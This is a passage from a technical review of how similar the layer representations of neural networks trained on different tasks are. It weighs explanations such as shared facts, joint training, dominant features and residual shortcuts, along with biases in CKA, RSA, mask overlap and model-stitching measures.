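As the overlap grew, each network also had more attributes to learn. The rise in CKA could therefore come from sharing tasks or from learning more of them (the joint-training explanation). Comparing the CKA between two shape-only networks with the CKA between two networks that learned all three attributes would help separate these explanations, since the overlap is complete in both pairs. The scores also measure only the output of the shared layers, so they don't show what happened in the middle layers.

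### Does joint training lead to one code?

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, published in February 2026, Park tested whether learning more tasks makes networks more alike. The tasks were not image classification. Park gave 5,075 real cities random ID numbers and trained small six-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer geometric questions about them. Given the IDs of two cities, for example, a model had to output the distance between them. The models never received the coordinates. There were seven tasks:

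- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside such a shape
- whether two lines between cities cross

At layer 5, CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, excluding the crossing task, which the models couldn't learn on its own. Between models trained on two tasks each, CKA was always above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. Adding a third task left the average at layers 4 to 6 at about 0.85.

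All seven tasks depend on the cities' coordinates, and linear probes could recover these from most of the single-task models. Needing the same information was not enough to produce high CKA. The single-task models arranged the cities differently. For example, distance models arranged them in threads, while angle models spread them over a surface. Park explains the effect of joint training with an idea from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a proposal that networks trained on different tasks come to represent the world in similar ways. The idea is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one.

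The models differed in how many distinct examples they saw, as well as in the number of tasks. Every model trained on 42 million examples, counting repeats, but Park generated one million distinct examples per task, so a two-task model saw twice as many distinct examples as a single-task model, each half as often. Training single-task models on two million distinct examples would show whether this variety contributed to the convergence.

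Similarity between single-task models was also lower at layer 3 than at layers 4 to 6. This is one of the few cases where tasks become more alike with depth. The likely reason is that a city's ID is random, so the model has to combine the digits and look up the city before it can represent its location. This doesn't apply to photographs of faces, where the face is already visible in the input.

Joint training didn't remove every difference between the tasks either. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities. Fine-tuning on angles taught the model to use the new cities in the other tasks too, but fine-tuning on distances taught it to use them only for distances, even though it appeared to have a single map of the world. Models trained only on distances also had the least in common with the other single-task models.

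Joint training can also leave tasks with largely separate units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained networks with 256 hidden units on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth function that never goes negative, 74% of units varied much more in activity during one task than during the other, for one pair of unrelated tasks. With tanh, which can go negative, only 30% did. Both kinds of network reached over 95% accuracy on every task. How much tasks share units therefore depends on the activation function as well as on joint training.

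### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalizes the related idea that a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task. Each extra demand rules out some solutions, so the remaining ones should be more alike.

They define difficulty separately for each layer. A unit counts as used if its nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task's inputs. The difficulty of a task at layer $\ell$, written $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest number of used units with which the network can keep its error at or below $\varepsilon$. Let $d_\ell$ be the total number of units in the layer. Suppose that two networks solve the task this well and that, at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. Then

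$$\text{share of units with an exact counterpart} \;\geq\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

If the task needs at least 384 of a layer's 512 units, at least 75% of the units must match one to one, apart from rescaling.

The proof is easiest to picture with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each ReLU unit has a kink where it switches on, and the next layer's activations change slope there. A linear map can't remove a kink or move it to different inputs. The two networks can therefore agree both before and after the nonlinearity only if their kinks are in the same places, which means their units match.

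Yamins and Nayebi then show that agreement can spread backwards through the network, a process they call zippering. This requires the further assumption that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is redundant. There is then essentially only one way to build a layer's activations from the units below it, so agreement at the last layer forces agreement at the layer before, and so on towards the input. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, though, and the researchers leave open whether it favors the exceptions and how close real networks are to minimal.

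The theory doesn't explain why age and smile networks would be alike, because it assumes that the two networks already agree at the last layer. Yamins and Nayebi state clearly that it concerns two solutions to the same task. It could help explain why two smile networks agree, or why two networks that both learned age and smiling do. But Park's models agreed without sharing a task, so that result needs a different explanation. Zippering also wouldn't make only the middle layers alike, since it brings the first layers into agreement as well.

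### Does one easy feature dominate?

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments in *What shapes feature representations?* suggest that high similarity can come from a single feature. They made images of objects that varied in shape, texture and color, with ten options for each. They trained separate networks to recognize each attribute, then compared the networks' upper layers using representational similarity analysis.

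Networks trained on one attribute resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another attribute. Linear probes suggested that this was because training on different attributes changed the networks in different ways. Shape, texture and color were all partly readable from the upper layers of an untrained network, and training strengthened the attribute that the network had to recognize while partly suppressing the others.

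By contrast, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar representations, which differed from those of untrained networks. The studies used different similarity measures, but the difference in tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Both CIFAR tasks involve naming objects, which probably requires many of the same features, whereas a network can recognize an object's color without detecting its shape. The contrast between these results is some of the better evidence that tasks have similar representations when they depend on the same facts about an image.

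Hermann and Lampinen tested joint training on lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. One half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature called XOR, which is whether exactly one of two inputs was on. As mentioned earlier, the jointly trained networks learned both features but resembled networks trained on the easy one alone. Likewise, two networks could get a high similarity score because they share one easy task, even if their other tasks have nothing in common.

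Hard features can also lower the score between networks that solve the same problem. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two ways of computing XOR using two hidden units:

| Inputs | First network: "both on", "at least one on" | Second network: "only the first on", "only the second on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

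The first network subtracts its first unit from its second to get the answer, and the other network adds its units. Both are always right. But the first network gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical activations and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) farthest apart, while the second does the reverse. Their RSA score is negative, and exactly −1 with squared distances. CKA, which can't be negative, is 0.2. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that large networks usually get positive scores because they contain parts of both solutions.

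This is compatible with the claim that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, because the two accounts use "hard" differently. XOR is hard because it needs a nonlinear computation, but it is easy in Yamins and Nayebi's sense because two hidden units are enough. The last hidden layer in Hermann and Lampinen's networks had 64, which leaves a lot of room for different solutions. The two tiny networks in the table have no spare units and still differ, probably because four separate inputs are too few to determine where each unit's kink lies.

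The feature that dominates a network's representations isn't always the easiest to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained image classifiers to recognize color, shape and texture at once. In convolutional networks without shortcuts, color explained the most variance after the last convolutional layers. Its lead was smaller in the layer just before the output, so a dominant feature could make networks look more alike before the final layers than in them. In residual networks, shape dominated even though the networks still learned color fastest.

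A dominant feature makes two networks look alike only if it is the same in both. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes very wide or deep networks in which a long run of layers had nearly identical representations. That similarity nearly vanished when the researchers removed the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. They were comparing layers of one network, not tasks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced the component to a small number of images with similar background colors. Those colors differed between networks that started from different random weights, so a dominant feature of this kind would tend to make separate networks look less alike.

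### Do residual layers simply pass similarity along?

A residual block adds its own output to its input:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

If the update $F_\ell$ is small, the block barely changes the activations. In 2016, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* reported that deleting a single layer from a trained residual network hardly affected its performance.

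Two networks can therefore look very similar even if their blocks compute unrelated things. Suppose the shortcuts carry the same activations in both networks, but the updates added to them are unrelated. Suppose also that the updates cover as many directions as the shared activations, with a tenth of the variance in each direction. CKA between the updates is then about 0, but CKA after the shortcut is $1/(1+0.1^2)$, or about 0.99. If ten such updates accumulate in the same directions, their variance equals that of the shared activations, and CKA falls to 0.5.

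*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) found much the same pattern in 50-layer residual networks. Some networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, while others used SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image. Beyond the first few layers, the two kinds of network had dissimilar activations inside the blocks but similar ones after the shortcuts. In the last group of blocks, the activations after the shortcuts quickly diverged too.

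*Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary residual networks with networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, both trained to classify CIFAR-10. With 110 layers, CKA between the two dropped inside each block and returned to nearly 1 wherever a shortcut rejoined.

Vision transformers also have shortcuts, and their layers often form long runs with similar representations. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) replaced the layers of DINOv2 with two blocks, each applied repeatedly. A linear probe on the result kept 96% of the original model's ImageNet accuracy. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) likewise describes groups of neighboring layers as largely redundant. In a network like this, a similarity profile could stay flat across many middle layers because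 little changes from one layer to the next.

Shortcuts can keep middle layers alike, but they don't explain how middle layers could become more alike than the first ones. If the first layers differ between tasks, the shortcuts carry that difference forward as well.

### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies varies all four causes, but a single experiment could. Researchers could start with images like those in ColorShapeDigit800K, so that every network sees the same pictures, and make these comparisons at every layer:

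| Comparison | If middle-layer similarity falls sharply, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need the same fact (is the digit odd, is it above 4) against tasks that need different facts (is the digit odd, is the shape red) | Shared facts |
| Networks that learn two tasks each against networks that learn one, with no task in common between the networks compared | Joint training |
| CKA before and after removing the first principal component | A dominant feature |
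| Networks with shortcuts against networks without them | Residual layers |

Each comparison needs several networks per condition and a within-task baseline. The number of distinct training examples should also stay the same, which it did not in Park's experiment. Very deep networks are hard to train without shortcuts, so the last comparison would work best in a fairly shallow network, or with shortcuts missing from only one stage, as Li, Kim and colleagues did in one test.

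The result of removing the first principal component could be ambiguous, because that component might carry the fact that both tasks need. Researchers could use a linear probe to test what it encodes. If it encodes the digit, and both tasks are about the digit, the fall in similarity supports the shared-facts explanation. If it encodes the background color, the similarity had little to do with either task. This part of the experiment requires no new training, so researchers could try it first on existing networks, such as those Xie and colleagues trained.

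## Can the measure itself produce the pattern?

Yes, measured similarity can rise or fall with depth even when what the tasks share does not change. The most common distortions raise the scores of early layers, so they are more likely to hide a difference between tasks at the first layer than to create one. A few others can produce low scores at both ends of the network and high scores in the middle, even for tasks with nothing in common.

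### Early layers inherit the similarity of the images

Two photographs of dark-haired people against a white wall have similar pixels, so they usually get similar activations in the first layers of any network. This shared similarity, which comes from the images, raises both RSA and CKA between networks.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained 18-layer residual network. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between their first layers was 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should share learned features.

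Their correction subtracts the part of each layer's similarities that the pixels predict:

1. Take the dot product of every pair of images as raw pixels. Call this table $K^0$.
2. Do the same with one layer's activations, which gives a table $K$ for each network.
3. Find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K$, and subtract it:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

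4. Set any negative eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ to zero, because CKA needs a table that could have come from dot products.
5. Calculate CKA from the two adjusted tables.

If the pixels account for 90% of the sum of squares in both networks' tables and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between the tables is 0.9 before step 3 and 0 after it.

The correction lowered CKA to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, reversing their order. With only 20 images, some of that 0.43 may be chance agreement, since CKA between unrelated tables is above zero on average.

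In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each pair scored clearly higher than pairs of noise-filled random networks. With ordinary CKA, nearly all the trained pairs did so in the first two of eight blocks, and none did after that. With the corrected version, all of them did so in the first four blocks and none in the last four. They suggest that the late layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also note that the correction assumes pixel similarity simply adds to whatever else a layer represents, which is less plausible in deep layers.

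The correction removes the most similarity at the layers where the pixels matter most, so it can turn a profile that falls with depth into one that starts low. A low start would not show that the tasks differ at the first layer, since pairs trained on the same task would drop there too. The within-task baseline therefore needs the same correction.

Whether inherited similarity is an error is also debatable. If two first layers both preserve how similar the images are in their pixels, the layers do represent the images alike. But this doesn't show that training on the two tasks made them alike.

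### The first layer may stay close to its random start

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer of a network with itself at different points in training. They trained 18-layer residual networks for 4,000 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks could label almost every training image correctly. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the first layer's CKA with its random starting point was high throughout and ended near 1. Late in training, the first layer was more similar to its random starting point than to its state when the network did best on new images.

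The same first layer from late in training also resembled random first layers from unrelated runs. Two networks can therefore have highly similar first layers without starting from the same weights, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that the images alone can produce high similarity there.

The return towards randomness occurred only in sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam. It didn't occur with plain gradient descent, but first-layer CKA was still very high throughout training.

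CKA may also understate how much the first layer learns. Sharon and Dar trained linear probes on that layer at different times during training and measured how often the probes gave the same answer. They compared the probes on 2,500 points from each of 500 planes, with each plane passing through three training images. Agreement between probes varied much more than CKA did, which suggests that features relevant to the task had changed considerably.

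A first-layer CKA near 1 between an age network and a smile network is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same features. They may have learned little in that layer, or learned different things that barely affect CKA. Comparing both with untrained networks would help. If the age and smile networks have a CKA of 0.97 with each other and 0.97 with an untrained network, their similarity is no evidence that they learned the same features.

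### Layers with more units than images

Ordinary CKA also rises when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with tables of random numbers. They kept 1,024 rows and widened one table from 10 to 250,000 columns, and CKA increased although the tables had nothing in common. For two random tables with $N$ images and $P$ units each, the approximation they give reduces to

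$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

Convolutional classifiers usually produce far more numbers per photograph in early layers than in late ones. Applying the formula to the layer sizes of a standard 18-layer residual network gives:

| Layer | Numbers per photograph | Chance CKA, 1,000 images | Chance CKA, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 802,816 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
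| Last convolutional layer | 25,088 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| After averaging over positions | 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Random numbers would thus give the falling profile that most studies report. Real layers have lower chance levels than this, because neighboring positions in an image have correlated activations. What matters is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component, the effective dimension is $D = (\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling one network's images:

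$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{N-1}.$$

Murphy and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They compared recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at photographs with successive layers of two image classifiers. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer even after they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its photograph. The rise therefore could not have come from similarities in how the brains and the classifiers represented the images.

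Debiased CKA removes the bias that comes from comparing each image with itself, so its average over shuffles is zero at every layer, regardless of the effective dimension. With 1,000 images, its value for a single shuffle typically differs from zero by only about 0.001. RSA usually leaves out each image's distance from itself, so its average over shuffles is also zero. Neither measure removes the similarity that comes from the pixels.

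### Different images for each task

If each task has its own photographs, the rows of the two tables don't correspond. Software will still return a CKA score when the sets are the same size, but the score depends on the arbitrary order of the rows. The average score over all possible orders is the chance level above, which depends only on the two layers' effective dimensions.

This can produce the pattern in question. Suppose the two tasks have nothing in common, and both networks have an effective dimension of 20 in an early layer, 200 in a middle layer and 20 in a late one. With 1,000 photographs, average CKA would be 0.02, 0.20 and 0.02, so the tasks would appear most alike in the middle layer.

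Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, tried to make comparisons across datasets meaningful by adding information about the task. For each image $i$ they took a layer's activations $f_i$ and the gradient $g_i$, which describes how the network's error would change if the activations changed. They then multiplied the two kinds of similarity:

$$K_{ij} = (f_i \cdot f_j)\,(g_i \cdot g_j).$$

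The same activations can give different values of $K_{ij}$ for different tasks. For example, two smiling faces, one young and one old, may have similar activations in an early layer. Their gradients usually point in similar directions in a smile network, which makes $K_{ij}$ positive, but tend to point in opposite directions in an age network, which makes $K_{ij}$ negative.

To handle datasets of different sizes, Tang and colleagues randomly combined the images into a fixed number of groups. They tested the method on ten 18-layer residual networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With activations alone, scores between datasets were low and had no clear order, and Tang and colleagues call such scores "nonsensical". With gradients, networks trained on the same dataset were most alike. The two CIFAR datasets resembled each other more than either resembled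 SVHN, and CIFAR-10 was closer to SVHN than CIFAR-100 was.

That is the order Tang and colleagues wanted. They reasoned that CIFAR-10 should be closer to SVHN because both have ten classes, which is a weak similarity. The images are also still not paired across datasets, so the score can reflect only overall properties of each table, such as its average relative to its spread.

The method looks more promising when the tasks use the same photographs, as in CelebA. It would work even in a plain shared trunk, where the activations are identical for every task but the gradients differ. Each layer would then have one table for age and another for smiling.

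### A few images can dominate a layer

Block structure, the long runs of similar layers mentioned earlier, depends on a few images that produce unusually large activations. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, leaving out the 10% of images with the most influence on the first principal component removed the block in all three training runs of a 164-layer residual network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

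A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. It has 1,000 images whose activations vary equally in 100 directions, with no relationship between two layers, so CKA is about 0.09 by chance. If ten of the images have activations five times the usual size, all pointing in one direction within each layer, CKA rises to about 0.8, although the layers are still unrelated on the other 990 images. Debiasing doesn't remove the effect, because the ten images really do resemble one another in both layers. The block-structure study used an unbiased estimator and still found the blocks.

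The effect on a profile depends on the set-up. Separate networks look less alike because different images dominate in each, but in a single trunk with a task signal, the same images would probably dominate for every task. This would raise the similarity between tasks in the middle layers but not in layers outside the block, so scores would be low at both ends of the profile.

Blocks are more likely when the network is large for the amount of training data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that smaller networks developed them when the training set was reduced. A large network trained on a small collection of labelled faces could therefore develop blocks.

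### Masks overlap by chance

Suppose two random masks each keep a fraction $d$ of a layer's weights. A given weight is in both masks with probability $d^2$, and in at least one with probability $2d-d^2$. For a large layer, the expected Jaccard similarity is therefore about

$$\frac{d^2}{2d-d^2} = \frac{d}{2-d}.$$

Random masks that keep 92% of the weights would score about 0.85, and random masks that keep 47% would score about 0.31. The CIFAR-10 class masks in *Routing the Lottery* have almost exactly these average overlaps in the shallow and deep layers, respectively. If the masks had those densities, chance would explain almost the entire fall in overlap. The slightly higher overlap between related classes suggests that the masks were not completely random, but the fall with depth is hard to interpret without the density of each layer.

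Mask density can also make the middle layers look more similar across tasks. Random masks that keep 50% of the first layer, 90% of the middle layers and 50% of the last would score 0.33, 0.82 and 0.33.

A low overlap can be better evidence of sharing than a higher one, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many weights the masks keep. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, masks that kept 5% of the weights had an overlap of roughly 0.25, about ten times the 0.026 expected by chance. For masks that keep 47%, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.31. The networks in the paper had the same starting weights, though, which may account for some of the excess. To compare layers, a researcher can report the excess over chance as a share of the maximum possible excess, $(J-J_0)/(1-J_0)$, where $J$ is the measured overlap and $J_0$ is the chance level.

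### Calibration can change the shape too

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a general correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle one network's images many times, typically 200, and recalculate the score each time. They then find a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

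$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

The same shuffles can also provide a significance test. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,001. A significant result shows only that the networks agree more than they would on mismatched images. Even two untrained networks would probably get a significant result at the first layer, because shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from the pixels.

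Rescaling can change the shape of a profile, as these invented scores show:

| Layer | Raw CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The raw scores fall steadily, but the calibrated ones are highest in the middle. The early calibrated score is also sensitive to small changes in the raw score. If the raw score were 0.98 instead of 0.97, the calibrated score would be 0.50 instead of 0.25.

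Researchers disagree about a similar effect in comparisons of vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. They concluded that much of the apparent convergence came from the models' size. Shi, Han and colleagues argue that this drop can come from calibrating the highest score among all pairs of layers, because the threshold then depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend.

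The safest way to measure a similarity profile is to compare layers at depths fixed in advance, using debiased CKA. Debiased CKA has the same chance level at every layer, so it needs no rescaling that could distort the profile's shape. A researcher who instead matches each layer with its most similar counterpart must apply the same selection to the shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by applying each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once and then picking the best match again.

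### Controls for a credible profile

Besides the procedure described earlier, a credible profile needs the controls below, and the within-task baseline should go through the same corrections:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Score untrained networks with the same architecture at every layer | Whether the images and architecture alone produce the similarity |
| Use debiased CKA, and repeat it with shuffled images | Whether the number of units affects the score |
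| Plot the profile with and without the similarity of the pixels | How much the early layers inherit from the images |
| Leave out the 1%, then the 10%, of images that dominate each layer | Whether a few images make layers look alike |
| For masks, report each layer's density and expected overlap | Whether chance explains the change with depth |
| For masks, make two per task from the same starting weights, with the training images in a different order | Whether tasks differ more than repeated runs do |

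## Does a similarity score show what a layer does?

Not by itself. Suppose an age network and a smile network score 0.9 on debiased CKA at their fifth layers, and the score passes every control. Someone could take this to mean any of three things:

- The layers have similar geometry, so the same photographs are close together in both.
- They carry the same information, so anything a reader can get from one is also available in the other.
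- Later layers use them in the same way.

CKA and RSA measure only the geometry, and none of these claims implies the next.

Layers with nearly the same geometry can carry different information. In the four-face example, suppose a layer represents wrinkles at a tenth of the mouth's strength. Deleting wrinkles from the layer would leave CKA above 0.999, but the layer would no longer carry any information about them. Only a score of exactly 1 rules this out, because one layer is then a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, at least on the images tested.

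Layers can also carry the same information and still have a low similarity score, as the earlier example showed. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplicating features can push CKA towards zero.

Two tasks may use the same information differently. In a plain shared trunk, both heads receive identical activations but may rely on different filters. Later layers may also ignore some of the information. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained only on rotation still encoded the object's category, which the task didn't require.

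Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a precise definition of carrying the same information for a task. Call the two layers $A$ and $B$, and the label $t$. The layers are equivalent for that label when

$$I(A; t \mid B) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(B; t \mid A) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the first layer adds about the label once the second is known, so neither layer adds information about the label beyond what the other carries. Layers that are equivalent for exact age are also equivalent for age group, because age group can be computed from age, but the reverse need not hold. Layers that carry identical information about the whole photograph are equivalent for every label that depends only on the photograph. Layers can also be equivalent for a label without carrying identical information about the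 photograph. For example, two age networks could discard different parts of the background and still be equivalent for age.

The definition assumes a reader that can extract everything in a layer, but real readers are weaker. For example, a linear probe can't compute the XOR of two bits from a layer that holds only those bits, though a small nonlinear network can. Almudévar and Ortega therefore treat similarity as relative to the reader.

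### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that function and representation can come apart in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Its hidden layer is $h = W_1x$ and its output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, since

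$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1 = W_2W_1.$$

But the dot product between images $i$ and $j$ in the hidden layer changes from $x_i^\top W_1^\top W_1x_j$ to $x_i^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1x_j$. If $Q$ is a rotation, $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, so the dot product stays the same. If $Q$ stretches some directions more than others, RSA and CKA can change even though the network's outputs stay the same. Changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with exactly the same hidden layer.

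A network can solve the same task with very different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. They also trained a network with ReLU units on MNIST digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

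Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants. The proof also shows when geometry does reflect the task. Among the best solutions, those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights overall all have the same dot products between images, and the task's data fully determine these dot products. These solutions are also the least sensitive to random noise in the weights. Noise in $W_1$ is multiplied by $W_2$, and noise in $W_2$ is multiplied by the hidden activations, so keeping both small reduces the effect of noise on the output.

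A network can perform well on new data, or be robust to input noise, without belonging to this group. Two equally accurate age networks could therefore have a low RSA score. The risk is probably smaller for networks trained from small starting weights, which gave task-specific representations in the MNIST experiment. But Braun and colleagues also found that minimizing the size of all the weights gives a different geometry from minimizing the activations and output weights. Two networks that differ in this way could compute the same function and still score below 1.

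### Stitching one network into another

Stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's layer. To test the fifth layer of a smile network in an age network:

1. Freeze both networks and cut each one after layer five.
2. Feed the smile network's activations through a small trainable connection into the rest of the age network. In convolutional networks, the connection usually recombines the channels in the same way at every position.
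3. Choose the connection's weights.
4. Measure how accurately the combined network predicts age, compared with the original age network.

Let $f(x)$ be the smile network's activations at the cut, $g(x)$ the age network's, and $T$ the connection. Task loss matching trains $T$ to make the combined network predict age well. Direct matching trains $T$ to reproduce the age network's usual activations by minimizing the distance between $T(f(x))$ and $g(x)$, which requires no labels.

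In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both methods on pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained one of the architectures on CelebA's 40 attributes. With task loss matching, the combined networks often performed almost as well as the originals. The worst result came after the first convolutional layer of a 20-layer residual network, where the combined network kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers. They also found that CKA did not reliably predict how well a combined network would perform.

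In 2024, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* showed that success with task loss matching can be badly misleading as evidence that two layers do the same job. The researchers trained ten 18-layer residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They first connected layers within the same network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. They then compared separate networks, where each layer should be most similar to its counterpart at the same depth. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

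| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Separate networks, residual | Separate networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task loss matching often scored a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. It also gave high scores to pairs of layers far apart in the network.

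The likely reason is that the connection learns to produce activations that don't normally occur in the receiving network but happen to lead to the right answers. To check this, the researchers trained a separate detector for each layer to recognize unusual activations. In most cases, the detector completely separated the activations made by task loss matching from the layer's usual ones. The main exceptions were early layers connected to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

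In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. If each cluster stands for one class, the connection presumably only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiving network assigns to that class. A successful stitch near the output may therefore show only that both networks have already grouped the images by class.

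Task loss matching is still useful when it fails. If a connection trained to predict age can't make the smile network's layer work in the age network, the two layers are probably not interchangeable, at least through such a simple connection.

### How far direct matching helps

Direct matching passed the tests within a single network, and it tracked usable information better than CKA. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* removed more and more directions from a layer and checked whether each score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. Across six combinations of architecture and dataset, the rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching, judged by accuracy, and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

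But direct matching can be too strict because it measures error across all the activations, including parts that later layers ignore. Suppose background color accounts for most of the variance in the age network's fifth layer but has no effect on the network's answer. A connection from the smile network could reproduce the features needed to predict age and still have a large error because it gets the background color wrong.

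It can also overstate similarity. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) added a colored pixel to each CIFAR-10 image, with the color indicating the class. A network trained on these images relied on the pixel and did barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10. Both kinds of matching still gave high similarity scores between its deep layers and those of a network trained on the ordinary images.

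Their solution is to train the connection on images that look alike to only one of the networks:

1. Start with random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph.
2. Train the connection on these altered images, using the second network's responses to them as the target.
3. Test the combined network on real photographs.

If the second network also treats the altered images like the originals, the connection works on real photographs. If the second network relies on other features, it responds differently to the altered images, and the connection learns the wrong thing. With this method, the similarity between the colored-pixel network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that functional similarity has no ground truth, so they judged the method partly by whether its results made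 intuitive sense.

Stitching also needs to work in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as a perfect connection. The reverse often fails because the layer has discarded information. They propose dividing the combined network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy, and taking the lower result of the two directions. If the age network keeps 95% of its accuracy with the smile network's layer, but the smile network keeps only 70% with the age network's layer, the score is 0.70.

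### Ablation tests what each task needs

Stitching tests whether a task could use a layer from another network, while ablation tests which filters, weights or directions in activation space the task uses in its own layer.

Harming one task more than another is weak evidence that a group of filters is specialized. If removing the group lowers accuracy by ten points on age and one point on smiling, age may just be a more fragile task. The standard test is a double dissociation, in which removing one group harms mainly age and removing another harms mainly smiling, because fragility can't easily explain both results.

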